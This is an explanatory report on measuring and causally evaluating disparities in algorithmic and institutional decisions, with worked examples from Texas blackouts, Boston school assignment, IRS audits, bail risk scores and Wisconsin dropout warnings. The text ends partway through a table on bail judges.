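Rolling blackouts are supposed to keep each outage short by restoring power to one area as another loses it. In Texas, the longest unbroken outage averaged 31 hours, the political scientist Mark Jones told Texas Standard. In Harris County, 91% of residents lost power at some point, for 49 hours on average, which the University of Houston (2021) saw as a sign that rotation plans had failed. In E&E News' *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*, a spokesperson for Oncor, the state's largest power distributor, said outages did not stay short and rotating as planned because the crisis was so severe. The formula above suggests one way this can happen, since a deeper shortage leaves fewer circuits available for rotation.

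A rotation can also be unfair over several shortages. Suppose a utility has three blocks of homes, A, B and C, and must keep one of them off during a shortage, in two-hour turns. In an eight-hour shortage it cuts A, B, C and then A again. If it starts with A again in the next eight-hour shortage, A will have lost power for 8 hours in total, and B and C for 4 hours each. If it instead keeps a running total and always cuts the block that has lost the least so far, two blocks end up with 6 hours and the third with 4.

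Real circuits carry different amounts of demand, and the shortage changes from hour to hour, so a simple list may not work. An optimisation program can choose the schedule instead. For every circuit and every period, it decides between on and off so as to

minimise the largest value, over all circuits, of (weight × total hours off).

The total includes hours lost in earlier shortages. The program must cut enough demand in every period, leave exempt circuits on, and never keep a circuit off longer than a set limit, such as four hours. An hour without power can count for more on a circuit with many electrically heated homes or residents who depend on medical equipment. If no schedule meets all these conditions, as in the city with 70 exempt circuits, the operator has to decide which condition to relax, preferably before the storm.

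Balancing hours between circuits does not make the exemptions fair. In the city with 40 exempt circuits, the poor district still averages twice as many hours of power cuts as the rich one under a perfectly balanced schedule. To correct this, the utility would have to shrink the exempt circuits, for example by installing switches that separate a hospital from the houses around it.

### School places in Boston

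Until 2014, Boston had three large school zones, and children could attend any school in their zone or within a mile of home (O'Brien and Hill, 2020, *Evaluation of Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Plan*). Some parents wanted schools closer to home, and others worried about unequal access to good schools. The city replaced the zones with an algorithm that gives each child a list of schools based on their home address. The list must include a minimum number of highly rated schools, with Tier 1 as the top rating. Families rank the schools on their list, and a lottery assigns the places.

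The district then worked with researchers to study how this had affected children entering kindergarten and sixth grade. *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy* (O'Brien, Hill and Contreras, 2018) found that commutes had become shorter. For kindergarteners, the 75th-percentile commute fell by half a mile and more than two and a half minutes each way.

Access to good schools remained very unequal. The neighbourhoods running from South Boston through Roxbury to Mattapan and Dorchester, where most pupils are Black or disadvantaged, had few Tier 1 schools nearby. Children there had fewer such schools on their lists, faced more competition for places and were less likely to attend one. Those who got in travelled further. Roxbury, Mattapan and Dorchester had a third of the "practical access to top-tier schools" found in the city's northeastern and outer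 neighbourhoods, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Report asserts that assignment system fails city's minority students*. The Boston Teachers Union said only 5% of Mattapan students had access to top-tier schools. When O'Brien and colleagues counted Tier 2 schools as good too, the disparities were less striking for kindergarten but still strong for sixth grade.

The algorithm should have counted places per child instead of schools. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have two Tier 1 schools nearby, with a combined 80 places in each neighbourhood. If 160 children compete for those places in one neighbourhood and 480 in the other, the algorithm meets the guarantee in both, but a child's chance of getting a place is one in two in the first and one in six in the second. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an algorithm that accounts for this competition.

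The district also made a mistake when it built the sixth-grade lists. It started with schools that had kindergartens, then removed those without a sixth grade. In a few neighbourhoods this excluded schools the policy had promised, leaving families with fewer Tier 1 options than the rules required. A check of the written policy would have missed this, since the error was in how the district applied it.

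News reports blamed the algorithm more than the evaluation did. The Dorchester Reporter wrote that it had worsened segregation and kept Black and Hispanic students out of top schools. O'Brien and colleagues found less racial and geographic mixing, as white and Asian children became concentrated in a small number of schools that were more likely to be good, but they did not consider the change alarmingly large. They also point out that competition was already unequal under the old zones and that the new system did nothing to fix this. Daniel O'Brien said in Northeastern University's *Here's what happened when Boston tried to assign students good schools* that a city without good schools throughout cannot offer equal access to them. A better algorithm could share out the existing places more evenly, but only by sending some children further from home. To give everyone a good school nearby,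 Boston would have to create more good schools in the south of the city.

### How the map changes the disparity

Each of these comparisons depends on where someone draws the boundaries, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose a town has four blocks arranged in a square, each with 100 homes. In each western block, 80 homes belong to a minority group and 60 homes lose power. In each eastern block, 20 homes belong to the minority and 20 homes lose power. An analyst can pair the blocks in two ways.

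| District | Minority share | Homes without power |
|---|---|---|
| North | 50% | 40% |
| South | 50% | 40% |
| West | 80% | 60% |
| East | 20% | 20% |

Comparing northern and southern districts would show no disparity, but comparing western and eastern districts would show that the mostly minority district lost power three times as often. The choice of regional boundaries also affects the regional part of the Theil index and findings such as the concentration of US tax audits in five southern states.

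Smaller units help, but even the totals for the four separate blocks are consistent with very different outcomes for the two groups. If minority and majority homes in the same block were equally likely to lose power, 52% of all minority homes and 28% of all majority homes lost it. But if the 60 affected homes in each western block included all 20 majority homes, and the 20 in each eastern block were all majority homes, 40% of each group lost power. It is also possible that 80% of minority homes lost power and no majority homes did. The block totals are the same in all three cases. Inferring what happened to households from figures for areas is known as the ecological fallacy.

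Flores and colleagues ran into this problem with people who rely on electrical medical equipment. Severe outages were less likely in counties where a larger share of people on Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for older people, relied on such equipment. But in a separate survey of 1,038 Texans, households with such equipment had about twice the odds of a day-long outage. The two results don't measure quite the same thing, because the survey oversampled an oil-producing region and covered the whole previous year, while the county figures left out most users under 65. Still, a utility that relied on the county result alone might conclude that these households were safe. The study also linked severe outages to Hispanic residents in the county data and to Black residents in the survey.

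The choice of outage definition can affect large and small regions differently. Flores and colleagues counted a county as severely affected if at least 24 hours passed with 10,000 customers without power, or, under a second definition, with 20% of customers without power. Harris County had 377,327 customers without power at the peak, but this was only 17.5% of its customers, so it could not meet the second definition. The link with Hispanic residents appeared under the first definition but, for day-long outages, not under the second.

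When Shah compared areas only within the same county, the estimated effect of an area's minority share changed substantially, which suggests that much of the statewide disparity came from which counties were hit. An area's odds of losing power still rose by about 1% for each extra percentage point of minority residents. The within-county estimate is better for judging a local utility's choices, but it would be the wrong one for judging ERCOT because it leaves out any unfairness in how the cuts were divided between counties.

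### Spatial audits

A spatial audit tests whether outcomes cluster on the map more than chance would produce, and whether they cluster where a disadvantaged group lives. One common measure is Moran's *I*:

*I* = average product of neighbouring areas' deviations from the mean / average squared deviation.

Suppose six areas in a row have outage rates of 60%, 60%, 60%, 20%, 20% and 20%. The mean is 40%, so each area is 20 points above or below it. In four of the five neighbouring pairs, both areas are on the same side of the mean, so the product of their deviations is +400. In the other pair, the product is −400. The average product is 240, and dividing it by the average squared deviation of 400 gives an *I* of 0.6. A value near zero would mean little clustering.

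To see whether 0.6 could be luck, the auditor shuffles the six rates among the areas and recalculates. Two of the 20 possible arrangements produce a value of 0.6 or more, so chance alone would give a value that high one time in ten. With hundreds of areas there are too many arrangements to list, so auditors use a random sample of them. Lee and colleagues used 999 shuffles to test visits to shops and restaurants during the storm, and found strong clustering, with values above 0.8.

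A storm hits some places harder than others, so clustered outages aren't necessarily unfair. Flores and colleagues therefore compared each county's social make-up with the outages in the counties around it. They found clusters near the Mexican border and the Gulf coast where vulnerable groups and outages coincided. Testing each of about 250 counties at the usual 5% level would produce roughly a dozen false alarms even if there were no pattern, so they corrected for the number of tests.

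Clustering also makes ordinary statistical tests overstate the strength of the evidence. If one failed power line blacks out 50 neighbouring tracts, a standard test may count them as 50 separate pieces of evidence about race and outages, when they are closer to one. Flores and colleagues dealt with this by including the outages of neighbouring counties in their model. These tests all start from a given set of boundaries, so none of them removes the map-unit problem. An auditor should therefore repeat the analysis with several sets of boundaries, such as counties, tracts and block groups, and report a result as uncertain if it appears with only one of them. A utility could do better by using its meter records for each home, but those records don't normally include residents' race or income.

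## What if group membership or outcomes are not recorded?

An organisation may record its decisions carefully but be unable to compare racial groups because it never asked people their race. It may also know the outcomes of only some of its decisions. US tax audits have both problems. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on race, and it usually learns that a tax return was wrong only by auditing it.

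Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated the racial gap anyway in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. Using about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits, they concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. An audit can hurt even someone whose return is correct. The IRS typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund until the audit ends, and it generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer doesn't answer its letter in time.

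### Estimating race from a name and address

Proxy inference means estimating group membership from other data when nobody has recorded it. Elzayn and colleagues used each taxpayer's first name, surname and census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. Bayes' rule combines the three clues:

odds that a taxpayer is Black = overall odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × area ratio.

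Each ratio compares how common the name or area is among Black people with how common it is among others. Suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, so the overall odds that a taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88. If a taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, and the surname and area are each twice as common, the odds become 12 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 to 88, a probability of 62%. If the first name were instead half as common among Black people as among others, the probability would be 21%.

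Multiplying the ratios assumes that names and areas are unrelated among people of the same race. This is probably false, since relatives share surnames and often live near one another. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge this, but they got similar results using only addresses, a method that doesn't need the assumption. They also compared their estimates with the race that about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers had given when registering to vote. The two generally agreed, although the estimates were somewhat low for people claiming a tax credit for low earners.

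The method gave only 4.4% of taxpayers a probability of 90% or more of being Black. This group included roughly a third of the Black taxpayers in the data.

### Why not pick the likeliest race?

Counting everyone with a probability above 50% as Black can give the wrong gap. Suppose 1,000 taxpayers have names and addresses that imply a 70% chance of being Black, and another 1,000 have ones that imply a 20% chance. In total, 900 are Black and 1,100 are not. The IRS audits 30 people from the first group and 10 from the second. Assigning each person the more likely label gives audit rates of 3% for Black taxpayers and 1% for everyone else, a gap of 2 points. But this method counts 300 non-Black people as Black and 200 Black people as non-Black, and the true gap depends on how many of the 40 audited people are Black.

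| What made an audit more likely | Audit rate, Black taxpayers | Audit rate, others | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only things linked to name and address, such as local incomes | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
| Both kinds of thing | 3.4% | 0.9% | 2.5 points |
| Only things linked to race whatever the name and address, such as marriage rates | 4.2% | 0.2% | 4.0 points |

All three rows fit the same 30 and 10 audits. Elzayn and colleagues therefore calculate two estimates. One weights each person by probability, so the audit rate for Black taxpayers is

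(0.7 × 30 + 0.2 × 10) / 900 = 2.6%,

and the rate for others, calculated in the same way, is 1.5%. This gives the 1-point gap in the top row. The other estimate fits a straight line. The audit rate rises by 2 points as the probability of being Black rises from 20% to 70%, so it would rise by 4 points between 0% and 100%, which gives the gap in the bottom row. If both kinds of influence push audits in the same direction, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

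For the real returns, the lower estimate of the gap in audit rates was 0.81 percentage points (1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others), and the upper estimate was 1.34 points. Elzayn and colleagues expected both influences to act in the same direction. Black households have lower marriage rates, a difference that names and addresses don't fully capture, and unmarried claimants may face more audits. People with distinctively Black names also tend to have lower incomes. The North Carolina records supported both expectations, and records from six other states gave similar results.

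Without some such assumption, we can learn very little from the data. In the invented example, the 40 taxpayers the IRS audited might all be Black, or none might be, so the gap could be anywhere from 4.4 points in one direction to 3.6 in the other. Elzayn and colleagues report that bounds computed without such an assumption could not establish which group the IRS audited more.

### What drove the gap in audits?

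Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so any amount above the tax they owe is paid to them in cash. The IRS audited claimants more than four times as often as other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, but that explains only about a fifth of the gap. Roughly 70% came from differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants, although other ways of dividing up the gap put that share between 32% and 83%. Unmarried men who claimed dependents had especially high audit rates. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, puts the rate at about 14 times the national average for Black men in this group and six times for the other men in it.

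Black claimants might simply have made larger errors. Ordinary audits can't settle this, because the IRS chooses whom to audit, but it also audits a random sample and checks almost every line of those returns. Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 of these random audits to calculate

audit rate for errors of a given size = group's audit rate × share of its ordinary audits with such errors / share of its random audits with such errors.

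For example, if the IRS audits 3% of a group and finds errors above $5,000 in 20% of ordinary audits and 15% of random ones, it audits 3% × 20/15 = 4% of the people in the group with such errors. Larger errors were more common among Black claimants, but the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others at every size of error.

A policy choice explains much of the difference. The IRS's main programme for selecting EITC audits targets overclaimed credits rather than all underpaid tax. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate selection under each target while keeping the number of audits fixed.

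| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, others |
|---|---|---|
| Actual audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted underpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest true underpaid tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses because audits aimed at the two targets find different errors. Some people with substantial business income hide so much of it that they appear to qualify for the EITC. They may owe a lot of tax, but the law caps the credit, so a search for overclaimed credits gives them low priority. Most of the biggest cases involve non-Black taxpayers. Black claimants wrongly claim a child on about 27% of their returns, compared with 16% for other claimants. The rules contribute to this difference because people can claim a stepchild but generally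 can't claim an unmarried partner's child.

Elzayn and colleagues estimate that changing the target would raise the cost of EITC audits almost tenfold, but that the extra tax detected would far exceed the increase. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. With a fixed number of examiners, the IRS would have to audit fewer claimants.

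Prediction errors widened the gap. Selecting the largest true credit overclaims would produce a gap of about 1.1 points, but the actual gap was nearly 2. Missing records are one likely reason. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, and the father's identity is missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers, so a father can appear unrelated to his own child and his claim can look false.

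The IRS also counts some unanswered letters as proof of error. GAO found that the agency mainly measures success by how few audits end with no change, so an audit counts as successful if the taxpayer never replies and loses the claim. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. If planners send more audits to the kinds of return that counted as successes before, they may be selecting people who don't answer letters. GAO also found risk scores that differed by sex and dated from 2001.

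The IRS has partly blamed dishonest tax preparers for Black taxpayers' higher audit rate. It estimates in the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) that Black taxpayers make up 20% of EITC claimants and 26% of those who use high-risk preparers. The subcommittee could not verify that this raised their audit rate. That difference could hardly explain a threefold gap, and Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that preparer use was a substantial cause.

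### The IRS's correction

The IRS acknowledged the disparity in 2023 and promised to change how it chose EITC audits. Its most visible step was to do fewer of them. The responsible division started 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax. Over the same period, the division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

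Cutting audits reduces harm but does not necessarily make treatment equal. If the IRS had cut the 2014 audits of both groups by the same 53%, the audit rate would have fallen from 3.00% to about 1.41% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to about 0.49% for other claimants. The gap would have shrunk from about 2 percentage points to less than 1, but Black claimants would still have been nearly three times as likely to be audited.

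The IRS also began using a new scoring model in 2024 and worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing numbers. This helped considerably for mothers, but fathers' numbers were still often missing, especially for Black and Hispanic fathers. Two pilots went further. One uses machine learning to find overclaimed credits more accurately. The simulations suggest this can only partly close the gap, since even perfect knowledge of overclaims left more than half of it. The other pilot looks for wrongly claimed business expenses on EITC returns, which is closer to the change of target that Elzayn and colleagues recommend. But it covers only audits by post, which are better for checking claimed expenses than for finding hidden income.

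In May 2025, TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS planned to estimate the race of audited taxpayers once most audits had closed, but had not decided what to do with the results. IRS managers replied that they would use the published disparities as a baseline, and they agreed to monitor the demographics of audits every year. Officials also said that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of audit. The IRS could use the formula based on random audits to turn that principle into a target, such as a maximum difference between groups in audit rates at each size of error.

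The IRS had promised to publish the pilots' results, but none seem to have appeared by late 2026. GAO still lists all six of its 2024 recommendations as open, though its latest notes on them date from January 2025. The IRS has also lost much of its capacity to make the correction. It lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025, according to Williamson and Chen (2026), in *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the research unit that estimates taxpayers' race lost 63 employees who had worked at least part-time on AI. Money collected through audits fell by $3.5 billion in fiscal 2025, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*.

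The IRS is also under pressure to return to credit audits. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the improper share of refundable credit payments rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. Such figures have previously led Congress and watchdogs to demand more EITC audits. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, September 2026) described audits as still concentrated at both ends of the income scale. This does not show whether the racial gap among EITC claimants has changed.

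### When only some outcomes are visible

Few organisations have anything like the IRS's random audits. Most have only selective labels, which are outcomes recorded only for people who received one of the possible decisions. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants, and 54 of them repay. The repayment rate among borrowers is 90%, but nobody knows how many of the 40 refused applicants would have repaid. The rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 54%, if none of the 40 would have repaid, to 94%, if all of them would have.

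The missing data also makes fairness measures uncertain. Equal opportunity compares the share of potential repayers in each group who get loans. Here that share could be anywhere from 57% (54 out of 94) to 100% (54 out of 54). The ranges for two groups could easily overlap even if the groups were treated very differently.

| Method | Estimated repayment rate for all 100 | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
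| Look only at borrowers | 90% | Refused applicants would repay as often as borrowers |
| Bounds | 54% to 94% | None |
| Tighter bounds | 54% to 90% | Refused applicants would repay no more often than borrowers |
| Reweighting | 86% | Refused applicants would repay as often as borrowers with similar scores |
| Random approval | 82% | The people approved at random are typical of those refused |

Reweighting estimates how many refused applicants would have repaid by giving more weight to the borrowers who most resemble them. Suppose a lender approved all 50 applicants with high scores, and 46 repaid. It approved only 10 of the 50 with low scores, and 8 repaid. Each low-scoring borrower therefore counts as five applicants, which gives an estimate of 46 + 5 × 8 = 86 repayments if all 100 had been approved. This estimate is too high if the loan officer picked the 10 most promising low scorers,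 perhaps after reading their files. It is also sensitive to small changes, since one more default among those 10 would lower it by 5. If the lender had approved no low scorers, this method could not estimate their repayments.

The lender can replace the assumption with evidence by approving some refused applicants at random. Suppose it approves 10 of the 40 this way and 7 repay. That suggests 28 of the 40 would have repaid, bringing the total to 82 of all 100 applicants. Ten people are too few for a reliable estimate, but a lender that randomly approved 100 of 4,000 refused applicants could estimate the repayment rate for all 4,000 to within about 9 percentage points.

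Gathering this information burdens someone. If the lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, as in the earlier lending example, it loses $500 on those 10 loans, and three borrowers end up with a default on their record. A random tax audit burdens someone whom the IRS had no particular reason to suspect. Calculating bounds avoids these harms, so it is a sensible place to start. If the bounds are too wide to show whether one group fares worse, a small random trial is more convincing than reweighting, provided that the lender limits borrowers' losses.

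### An algorithm for long-run fairness

The problem gets harder when decisions also change applicants' later circumstances. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, propose an algorithm called SELLF, which uses a second model to predict the outcomes of refused applicants. When the aim is equal repayment rates across the whole of groups A and B, those predictions distort the measured gap by

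(refusal rate in A × prediction error in A) − (refusal rate in B × prediction error in B).

Suppose the lender refuses half of group A and a fifth of group B, and the model overestimates refused applicants' repayment rate by 10 percentage points in both groups. The estimated repayment rate is then 5 points too high for group A as a whole and 2 points too high for group B. The measured gap between the groups is wrong by 3 points, even though the model is equally inaccurate for both.

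To keep the true gap below 5 points, SELLF is designed to hold both the measured gap and the possible distortion below 2.5 points. It estimates the distortion by reweighting the outcomes of people approved so far. A penalty during training also discourages policies that make approved and refused applicants too different, so the algorithm approves some risky applicants it can learn from. Its guarantee holds only if everyone it might refuse had some chance of approval earlier.

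Valdrighi and colleagues tested SELLF in three simulations based on real data. The fourth column shows, for comparison, an existing fairness algorithm that had access to every outcome, including those of refused applicants.

| Simulation | What should be equal across groups | Gap, reward only | Gap, all outcomes visible | Gap, SELLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Share of potential repayers approved | 38 points | 5 points | 3 points |
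| Bail | Share of correct decisions | 9 points | 8 points | 5 points |
| School admission | Share who would pass an exam | 15 points | 12 points | 12 points |

The paper's text also gives SELLF's gap in lending as 5 points. Three fairness algorithms that used only approved applicants' outcomes left gaps of 30 to 41 points in lending. Every approved applicant who would repay has by definition received a loan, so these algorithms measured a gap of zero and had nothing to correct.

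SELLF's fairness reduced its reward. In lending, it scored about 1,246, compared with 1,625 for the algorithm that pursued reward alone, and both had started at 1,000. It also missed the 5-point target for school admission. A version that always refused the applicants it was least inclined to approve still kept the lending gap to about 5 points, which is encouraging because few real lenders would give every applicant a chance of approval.

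But each algorithm was trained on 500,000 simulated steps, under assumed rules for how people change. Valdrighi and colleagues recognise that learning through live decisions may be infeasible when the consequences are serious. For example, a court could hardly release defendants it considers dangerous to improve its data. SELLF also requires data on every applicant's group, which the IRS doesn't have.

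### Should organisations collect group data?

A subcommittee of the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity wants the IRS to collect data on race. It argues that the lack of such data kept the agency from identifying and countering the disparity, and that too little is known about Latino taxpayers and about Black taxpayers who don't claim the EITC.

The main privacy objection is that officials could later use the data for something else. A tax return already contains a person's income, family and address, and adding race would make it easier to single people out. Williamson and Chen report that the IRS's privacy protections have eroded since the change of administration in 2025, which makes this objection stronger than it was when the subcommittee wrote. Inferring race doesn't avoid the problem, because anyone with a list of names and addresses can do it without asking the people listed.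 An inferred probability is less useful for targeting an individual than a recorded answer, though it could still be misused.

Inference is also inaccurate for individuals. Treating the taxpayer with a 62% probability as Black would be wrong nearly four times in ten, which is too often to base an audit or compensation on it. The errors are uneven, since a Black taxpayer with a common name who lives in a mostly white area will count mainly as non-Black. Elzayn and colleagues also grouped Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black. Asking people directly would be more accurate, but some would decline. If those who most fear an audit were the least likely to answer, the recorded data would be biased too.

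These errors matter less when estimating a gap across millions of people, because researchers can check them against a smaller sample with known race. In the tax study, Treasury economists handled the steps that required names, kept the matching with voter records separate from the main analysis, left out political information and gave the other researchers anonymised results. The study established a large disparity without the IRS recording anyone's race. The case for asking people directly is stronger where the proxy method works less well, as with the upper estimate for taxpayers who don't claim the EITC. Even there, a voluntary survey of a sample, kept by a statistical office where audit staff can't search it, would provide much of the benefit at less risk than a question on every tax return.

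## How can one tell whether the system caused a gap?

Measuring a gap does not show what caused it. The gap may be older than the system, or something else may have widened it while the system was in use. A system's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second, so a researcher needs a baseline to approximate it. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam's live pilot had no such baseline.

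Suppose some courts adopt a risk score. Beforehand, they detained Black defendants 12 percentage points more often than white ones, and two years later the gap is 10 points. The score seems to have helped. But in similar courts without the score, the gap fell from 12 points to 7, perhaps because prosecutors stopped charging minor drug offences. So

effect on the gap = (10 − 12) − (7 − 12) = +3 points.

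The gap shrank, but the score left it 3 points wider than it would otherwise have been. This calculation assumes that, without the score, the gap would have changed by the same amount in both sets of courts. The assumption is more believable if the gaps moved together for several years before the score was introduced, but it is still unproven. A statewide law such as Kentucky's leaves no unaffected courts in the state to compare with.

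| Design | What the researcher compares | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Cases that chance assigned to the system, and the rest | The system affects only the cases assigned to it |
| Before-and-after series with a control group | Changes in places with and without the system | Both would have changed equally without it |
| Cut-off design | People just above and just below a threshold | Nothing else that matters changes at the threshold |
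| Quasi-random assignment | Similar people whose cases went to different decision-makers | The assignment has nothing to do with the people |

### The Dane County trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that an arrested person, if released before trial, will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return).

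From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County in Wisconsin tested whether seeing the PSA changed judges' decisions. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk issued the numbers in order, so prosecutors could not choose which cases came with scores.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

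| | Judge did not see the scores | Judge saw the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 21% | 16% |
| Men | 26% | 28% |
| Gender gap | 5 points | 12 points |
| White men | 24% | 27% |
| Non-white men | 29% | 30% |
| Racial gap among men | 5 points | 3 points |

The column for cases without scores shows that the racial gap was there without the PSA. Someone who looked only at the cases with scores would find a gap of 3 points and might blame the PSA for it.

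The gender gap more than doubled, but only 400 of the defendants were women, so chance could easily have shifted the gap by 6 or 7 points. Imai and colleagues also compared men and women who were equally likely to offend. They found some evidence that the scores made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards riskier men. The gap widened by a statistically significant amount for some defendants at risk of violent crime, although only 109 people in the data went on to commit a violent crime. They found no significant effect on the racial gap.

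The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), showed weaker effects than the interim ones. Showing judges the scores moved their decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge saw the score and 58% when the judge did not. But there was no significant change in crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The summary gives no result for gender, so it neither confirms nor overturns the interim finding.

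Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA was poor at telling risky people from safe ones in Dane County, and that bail made little difference. They estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. Of every 100 people with a new-crime score of 5, the PSA moved 13 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 behaved differently, the PSA would prevent misconduct by fewer than one person in 100.

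### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

A trial can also show whether judges made fewer mistakes, even though nobody learns how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 cases and judges grant 750 signature bonds in each. If 200 of the 750 people released offend in the half with scores and 210 offend in the half without, the scores have prevented 10 mistaken releases.

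The scores also prevented 10 mistaken uses of cash bail. Judges released 550 people who did not offend in the half of cases with scores, compared with 540 in the half without. Because the cases were divided at random, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released, so 10 fewer of them must have received cash bail in the half with scores. The total number of mistakes in each half is unknown, but it is 20 lower with scores. A researcher could repeat the subtraction for each racial group to see whether one benefited more.

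*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to interim data from Dane County and found that the PSA did not make judges' decisions more accurate. Following its recommendations automatically would probably have been worse, mainly because they were harsher than the judges' own decisions. The PSA recommended cash bail where the judge chose a signature bond in 21% of all cases decided without scores, and the reverse happened in 9%.

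The trial's estimate depends on the assumption that a score in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. The same judges handled both halves of the cases, so if they learned from the printouts which facts to look for, they may have looked for the same facts in odd-numbered cases too. The trial would then understate the PSA's effect. Imai and colleagues found support for the assumption in their data. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges and Dane County cases to study how judges' behaviour can bias such estimates. Randomising whole courts would reduce the problem but require many courts.

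The Dane County researchers also lacked some of the information judges heard, such as a lawyer's account of the defendant's job or family. This weakens Imai and colleagues' estimates of who was equally likely to offend, but it doesn't undermine the basic comparison between the two halves. A newer trial of the PSA in Utah recorded all the information available to judges, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses that trial to assess and improve the PSA.

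### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, predicted whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. It labelled about 11% of them high risk and 6% moderate risk. About 83% of the moderate-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of the high-risk ones. The system gave the high-risk label to pupils who were already more likely to drop out, so this gap does not show that the label did harm.

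*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used a cut-off design. The system labelled pupils high risk if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 75.5%, and moderate risk if it was just above. A pupil at 75.4% is hardly different from one at 75.6%, so a sudden jump in graduation rates at the cut-off is probably due to the label. The researchers fitted a line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off.

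Among 1,888 pupils within about one percentage point of the cut-off, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect. Changing a pupil's label from low to moderate risk had an estimated effect of 2.2 points, and that interval also includes zero. Neither estimate applies to pupils far from a cut-off, such as those almost certain to drop out.

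The system may also have given non-white pupils lower priority for help. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, it gave white pupils a score of about 0.35 and non-white pupils about 0.6. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore reach the white pupils first. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation.

A rough calculation suggests that any such effect was small. If the system wrongly withheld the high-risk label from 10 in every 100 Black pupils, and the label raises graduation by 4.8 points, these errors would lower the Black graduation rate by about half a point. If the label's effect is at the top of its confidence interval, they would lower it by 1.2 points. The actual gap in 2019–20 was about 19 points, with 94% of white pupils and 75% of Black pupils graduating on time.

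Differences between schools seem to matter far more. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produced 10% of its dropouts, and within a school, race and test scores were only weakly related to graduation. Perdomo and colleagues built one model using only facts about schools and districts, and another that added facts about each pupil. Among the 11% of pupils ranked most at risk, 68% graduated when the first model did the ranking and 61% when the second did. They argue that directing help to struggling schools would work about as well as using individual scores, although it would miss struggling pupils in good schools.

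It is unclear why the label had so little visible effect. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what they did. The help may have been ineffective, or pupils may never have received any. Perdomo and colleagues used only districts that logged in at least once a year, but a district could log in without giving any pupil extra help.

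### Comparing judges on a rota

New York City assigns bail judges to shifts by rotation, so people arrested at the same time and place face a strict or a lenient judge more or less by chance. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used this in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* to estimate how much of the racial gap in release remains between people who are alike in whether they would commit misconduct if released. In their main analysis, they count missing a court date or being arrested again as misconduct.

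The table shows an invented judge who sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants.

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
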